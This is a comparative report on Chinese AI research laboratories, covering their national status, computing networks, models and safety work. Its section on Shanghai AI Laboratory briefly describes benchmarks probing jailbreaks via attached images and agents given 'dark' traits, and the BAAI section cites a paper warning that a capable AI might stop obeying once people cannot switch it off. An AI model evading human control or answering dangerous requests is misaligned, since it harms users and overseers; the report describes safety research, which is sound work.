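| Formal status | Provincial laboratory with an unspecified place in the national system | Began as a provincial laboratory; very probably a national laboratory by 2020 | City-funded laboratory; national title unconfirmed | New-type research and development institution |
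| Main field | Intelligent computing | Networks, computing and AI | AI models and their evaluation | AI research and large models |
| Best-known results | Three-Body constellation, GeoGPT | Cloud Brain, China Computing Net | InternLM models, OpenCompass | Wu Dao models, BAAI Conference |

### How Peng Cheng gained national standing

Of the three, Peng Cheng is the most similar to Zhejiang Lab, because it began in almost the same way. On 22 December 2017, four months after Zhejiang founded its lab, Guangdong launched its first four provincial laboratories as a "reserve team" for national ones. One of them, a Shenzhen laboratory for cyberspace science, became Peng Cheng. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported that the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology led it. Its partners included Huawei, Tencent, the city's national supercomputing centre, and two large state-owned groups in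 aerospace and electronics.

Guangdong had its first two national laboratories by 2020, according to the province's science and technology plan for 2021–2025. One was in Shenzhen, whose own development plan lists the arrival of a national laboratory among the city's achievements for 2016–2020. Neither government names the laboratory in its account of those years, but Peng Cheng is the obvious candidate. If it was Peng Cheng, the lab became a national laboratory within about three years of its launch.

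Some outside observers are more cautious. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 review of Chinese institutions that do work similar to the US and UK AI safety institutes, cites only unofficial sources for Peng Cheng's national title. MERICS's *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, also from 2024, still describes Peng Cheng as a provincial laboratory. That label fits its origins, but it is hard to reconcile with Shenzhen's statement unless the city had a second laboratory of the right size and ambition.

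Peng Cheng's success may help explain why Zhejiang's bid failed. In 2017 Zhejiang wanted a "network information" national laboratory. Peng Cheng Laboratory, in Shenzhen, described itself as a base platform for the national strategic force in "network information" in a notice to recruit doctoral students, *2021年南方科技大学-鹏城实验室联合培养博士研究生专项计划招生简章* (2021). If Beijing wanted only one national laboratory in that field, Peng Cheng took the place. Nobody has published the reasons for the choice. One guess is that Peng Cheng's state-owned aerospace and electronics partners helped, since a national laboratory must also support national security.

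When China Telecom's cloud business opened a joint laboratory with Peng Cheng in April 2025, it called Peng Cheng an important part of the national strategic force but did not mention the title "national laboratory". Chinese institutions evidently don't always use the title for laboratories that probably hold it, so its absence from newspaper articles about Zhejiang Lab is weaker evidence than it seems that the lab lacks the title. Zhou Guohui's direct statement that the lab is "not yet listed" is much better evidence.

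### Peng Cheng's computing network and models

Peng Cheng has a leading role in a national project. Zhejiang Lab was guaranteed sub-projects, but these did not give it such a role. In 2021 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, began a programme to connect computing resources across the country. The programme became more urgent when US export controls cut China off from the most advanced AI chips. Peng Cheng leads a key part of it, China Computing Net (中国算力网), in collaboration with Huawei.

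The network is meant to join AI computing centres, data centres and supercomputers into one grid and share out their capacity. It combines different kinds of chips so developers can use whatever hardware is available. Gao Wen, Peng Cheng's director, compares the result to electricity because users would pay for computing power without caring where it came from.

MERICS warned that regional differences and rivalry between government bodies could still fragment the wider programme, which the authorities wanted running by 2025. The joint computing-network laboratory with China Telecom suggests that the technology still needed work that year.

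Peng Cheng also supplied the computing power for two of China's most advanced models of 2021, Huawei's PanGu-α and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, through Cloud Brain (云脑), a large AI computing system in Shenzhen. PanGu-α ran on Huawei's Ascend 910 processors. In April 2022 the lab and Huawei formed a joint research team to keep working with the second version of Cloud Brain, according to MindSpore's *Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei Set Up a Joint Scientific Research Team* (2022). MindSpore is Huawei's software framework for building AI models, an alternative to American frameworks such as PyTorch. Peng Cheng used it for its own open model, PengCheng Mind (鹏城脑海).

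Together these projects covered chips, software and finished models, all Chinese. It is less clear that Peng Cheng has remained a leader. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* could not establish whether the lab had supplied computing for any advanced model since 2021. *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a later MERICS profile, reports that Cloud Brain is helping to deploy models such as DeepSeek's R1 on Chinese chips. That is useful to a country short of American hardware, but running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

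Peng Cheng also uses its computers for astronomy and earth science, so Zhejiang Lab's science models don't give it a field of its own. In May 2023 Peng Cheng released Nebula, a cloud platform that runs on Cloud Brain II and prepares astronomical and satellite data for researchers. Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PengCheng unveiled Nebula System to support international big science projects* (2023) describes agreements with the National Remote Sensing Center of China and Guangzhou University, including work on data from the Square Kilometre Array, an international radio telescope.

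Peng Cheng also has the staff and students for more basic work. Its 2021 recruitment notice offered 30 doctoral places with Southern University of Science and Technology. The students would write their theses as part of major national research tasks that Peng Cheng had taken on, which the notice does not list. Peking University (2026) announced that a joint doctoral student of the university and Peng Cheng was co-first author of a February 2026 *Nature* paper on carrying signals between optical fibre and wireless networks.

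### Shanghai AI Laboratory

Shanghai's mayor, Gong Zheng, unveiled Shanghai AI Laboratory at the city's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2020. The city funds the lab, whose stated aims are to support China's AI industry and produce original AI theories and technologies. Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer vision company SenseTime, directed it until his death in late 2023. Zhou Bowen, who had spent many years at IBM, had taken over by mid-2024.

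Some unofficial sources call Shanghai AI Laboratory a national laboratory. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission says the city has three national laboratories but does not name them, so its count cannot confirm whether the lab is one of them. If it is, the lab cannot be used as an example of what an institute can do without the title.

Whatever its rank, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has had at least one national role. In July 2023 it began leading the development of national standards for large language models, with Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, China Mobile, iFlytek and Qihoo 360 working under it. These companies have far more customers and engineers than the laboratory. Its advantage was presumably that it did not compete with them commercially as they did with each other.

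Shanghai AI Laboratory releases its InternLM models openly and runs OpenCompass, a platform that ranks Chinese and foreign models on existing tests. Most of the tests measure abilities such as reasoning or general knowledge, but six concern safety issues such as toxic comments, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to adversarial attacks. By late 2024, OpenCompass had received more than ten times as many stars on the software site GitHub as the Beijing Academy's rival platform, though stars are only a rough measure of use.

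The lab's researchers have built safety tests of their own as well:

- MM-SafetyBench (2023) tests models that accept both text and images. The researchers found that a model was more likely to answer a dangerous request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, if the user attached a related picture. The benchmark checks for this weakness in 13 kinds of harmful situation.
- FLAMES (2024) measures how well models follow five categories of values in Chinese.
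- SALAD-Bench (2024) covers six broad areas of risk, including help with biological or chemical weapons and psychological manipulation. It tests methods of attacking and defending a model as well as the model itself.
- PsySafe (2024) looks at groups of AI agents working together, and at whether giving agents "dark" personality traits makes the group less safe.

Most of this work concerns how people might misuse a model. MM-SafetyBench, for instance, takes its scenarios from an earlier paper based on OpenAI's usage policy, so it does not test whether a model might act dangerously on its own. Zhou Bowen has, however, spoken publicly about humans losing control of AI. In July 2024 the lab and the city announced a Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, which *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests may have been a bid to become China's official AI safety institute.

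### The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence

Like Zhejiang Lab, BAAI is a new-type research and development institution, but both the Beijing city government and the science ministry fund it. It appears to have grown out of the "Zhiyuan Plan", which they announced at about the time BAAI was founded. The plan called for a high-level joint laboratory to study basic questions, and BAAI took its Chinese name from the word "Zhiyuan".

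BAAI made its reputation early as one of the first Chinese institutes to build very large models, notably the Wu Dao (悟道) series of 2021. It also built computing infrastructure and trained researchers. Its annual conference, arguably the most prestigious AI conference in China, included a forum on AI safety in both 2023 and 2024. Speakers at these forums included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

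BAAI has probably had more effect on AI safety by bringing people together than through its own research. In 2019 it convened the universities and companies behind the Beijing AI Principles, which called for continuous research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. It later co-hosted the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings mainly between Chinese and Western experts. Participants at the Beijing meeting discussed "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity", and BAAI staff signed the statements from all three dialogues held by October 2024.

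BAAI's evaluation platform, FlagEval, includes a category called "safety and values". Some of its questions test for harms that a foreign safety institute would recognise, such as helping with cyberattacks or disclosing private information. Others test whether a model damages the national image or slanders the Communist Party. In 2024 the platform had no tests for whether a model could escape human control, although BAAI's dean, Huang Tiejun, had written about that danger.

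Huang wrote a 2021 paper, *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, with Peng Cheng's director, Gao Wen, and others. They warned that a very capable system might stop behaving as people wished once they could no longer switch it off. Their proposed remedies included making systems easier to interpret, standardising development and strengthening international cooperation. Concern about extreme risks therefore extends to institutes with a national mission. Gao has also published recommendations in a party newspaper for keeping humans in control of AI.

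### Foreign partners and the Entity List

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* recommends five Chinese organisations as partners for the US and UK AI safety institutes. They include Shanghai AI Laboratory, for technical research, evaluations and international cooperation, and BAAI, for international cooperation. The other three are a think tank under the industry ministry, a national standards committee and a policy institute at Tsinghua University. Peng Cheng, which has the strongest claim to a national title, is not on the list, and neither is Zhejiang Lab.

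The review also considers Peng Cheng, whose researchers had worked on watermarking AI models and on aligning language models with people's differing preferences, but its close links to the Chinese military made it less suitable. Zhejiang Lab is not among the three state-backed research institutes in the review. To qualify, an organisation needed government links and more than one sign of work on safety research, standards or international cooperation. Zhejiang Lab clearly had government links, so it was probably left out because it had little visible safety work by 2024.

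Peng Cheng's military links are mainly in cybersecurity. It operates one of China's most sophisticated cyber ranges, a simulated network for practising cyber attack and defence. Fang Binxing, known as the father of China's internet censorship system, was behind the range, and analysts believe the military uses it to practise offensive operations. The lab also collaborates formally with the military's National University of Defense Technology. According to MERICS, about 410 of the lab's scientists work in fields likely to help military programmes, although this judgement is based on their fields rather than on each scientist's work.

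The US Commerce Department added Peng Cheng to its Entity List in January, almost certainly of 2025, given the profile's references to DeepSeek's R1. Exporters need a licence to send US technology to organisations on the list. The department considered the lab's work likely to support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. BAAI was added in March 2025, in a round of listings aimed at Chinese AI and advanced computing, so institutes without the national title can evidently face American restrictions too.

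Before its listing, Peng Cheng had many foreign contacts. Its researchers wrote 556 AI papers with colleagues in Europe between 2017 and 2022. Zhejiang Lab has more to lose from such a listing than a laboratory that works mainly for the Chinese state, because its claim to importance rests partly on GeoGPT's foreign users and UNESCO's support.

### What the national title brings

Peng Cheng's record suggests that the national laboratory title brings larger tasks. Peng Cheng leads a central part of the country's computing network, a bigger job than Zhejiang Lab's guaranteed sub-projects. But the state may have chosen it for the network because it already had Cloud Brain and a close partnership with Huawei, and those strengths could also have won it the title. Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on standards also shows that the state will put a laboratory in charge of national work without publicly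 confirming its rank.

The effect of a national title on computing power is harder to see. Guangdong lists Peng Cheng's Cloud Brain among the major scientific facilities it is building, so the machine is partly a provincial project. Zhejiang Lab assembled its 10,000-chip cluster without a national title. Rich provinces and cities can evidently buy large machines, but they cannot easily require other provinces to connect theirs, as a national network requires.

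National laboratory status can increase the host government's spending. In its plan for 2021–2025, Guangdong promised its national laboratories more matching funds from the province and the cities, along with buildings, recruitment services and special policies. It described this support as a requirement of running them. Zhejiang would therefore probably have to spend more on its lab if the central government made it a national laboratory, although the lab would also receive central funding. BAAI receives money from the science ministry as a new-type institution, so central funding does not require that status.

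Influence in AI has depended least on the power to direct other laboratories. BAAI didn't need that power to build some of China's first very large models or to become the country's main meeting place for foreign and Chinese experts on AI safety. It did need a wealthy city government for both, and being in Beijing, close to the ministries and the leading universities, must have made it easier to bring people together. Hangzhou has the money and a strong university, but fewer of the other advantages.

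Guangdong's plan is also relevant to the argument over terms, because the province wants to make clear that its provincial laboratories are part of the strategic force and to have them take on major national projects.
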